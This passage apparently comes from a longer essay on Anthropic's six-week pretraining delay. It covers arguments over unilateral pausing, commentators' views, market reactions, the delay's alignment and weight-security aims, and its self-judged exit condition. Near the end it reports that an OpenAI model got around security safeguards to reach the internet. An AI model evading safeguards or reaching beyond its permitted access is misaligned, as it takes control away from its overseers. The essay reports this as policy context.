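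A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if Anthropic stays in the race and a 60 percent chance if it leaves the race to others. Stopping alone is then a bad bet, unless it persuades the others to stop. If everyone stopping would raise the chance to 95 percent, and q is the chance that they follow, Anthropic should stop if:

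q × 95% + (1 − q) × 60% > 80%

This requires q to be above 57 percent. If Anthropic's presence makes less difference, and the chance without it is 75 percent, q only has to be above 25 percent. The argument therefore depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals, which its own staff are badly placed to judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic speeds up everyone else by trying to lead on safety while also leading on capability.

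Others think the danger does not justify slowing down. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September appeal, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, dissented. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect people and organisations to adapt slowly, which would limit how fast AI can change society. They want governments to put more effort into resilience and treat alignment as only one of several defences.

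But in a 2026 note, Narayanan also singled out AI that builds its successors without human involvement as the point where humans could lose their say. He called it a better target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence. Narayanan, a critic of extinction estimates, thus agrees with Amodei about what to regulate, though not necessarily about how or how soon.

Suspicions about the companies' motives are harder to test. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that a race costing billions may be a poor sales pitch. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that Anthropic went public only eleven days before announcing the delay, after raising $81 billion. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that its shares rose about 8 percent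 in early trading on the news. The rise suggests that investors did not expect the measures to cost the company much, but it does not show that Amodei was insincere.

### Checking the training delay

The delay is easier to judge than the whole dispute about AI because Amodei gave it two separate aims. One was to improve alignment, and the other was to better protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Experts disagree about whether a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, but hardly anyone disputes that companies should prevent theft. Delaying to protect the weights meets Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, since it would be useful even if the risk of extinction were negligible.

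Nobody has put a limit on the worst case for AI, as LA-602 did for atmospheric ignition. Estimates run from hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Amodei) to the end of humanity (Irving). A government can still use the smaller figure to work out how much the delay must reduce the risk. Suppose the delay costs $2 billion and a swarm attack would do $200 billion in damage. The delay is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of an attack by at least one percentage point.

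The public probably loses little from the delay. If it postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days, it probably postpones new medicines by about as little, so critics can't easily argue both that the delay is trivial and that it sacrifices great benefits. The forecast of a few days also doesn't account for how Anthropic uses the time. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company has moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects that include alignment. Their results might matter more than the days gained, but nobody can tell yet.

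The exit condition is the weakest part of the delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic therefore judges its own progress, as the flu researchers did when they ended their pause in 2013. The delay would be a stronger precaution if the company published its standard in advance and let the outside evaluators, who now include METR and SecureBio, decide whether the company had met it. The evaluators could also check the suspicion, raised by another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, that Anthropic had simply reached a point where it did not need to pretrain a model.

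Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. But a company with that kind of lead over China can wait six weeks without losing it, much as the United States could have postponed the Mike test. Its American rivals are closer behind, and no agreement requires them to wait too. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one got around security safeguards to reach the internet. On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have each chosen their own delay, and either can end its delay without asking the other.
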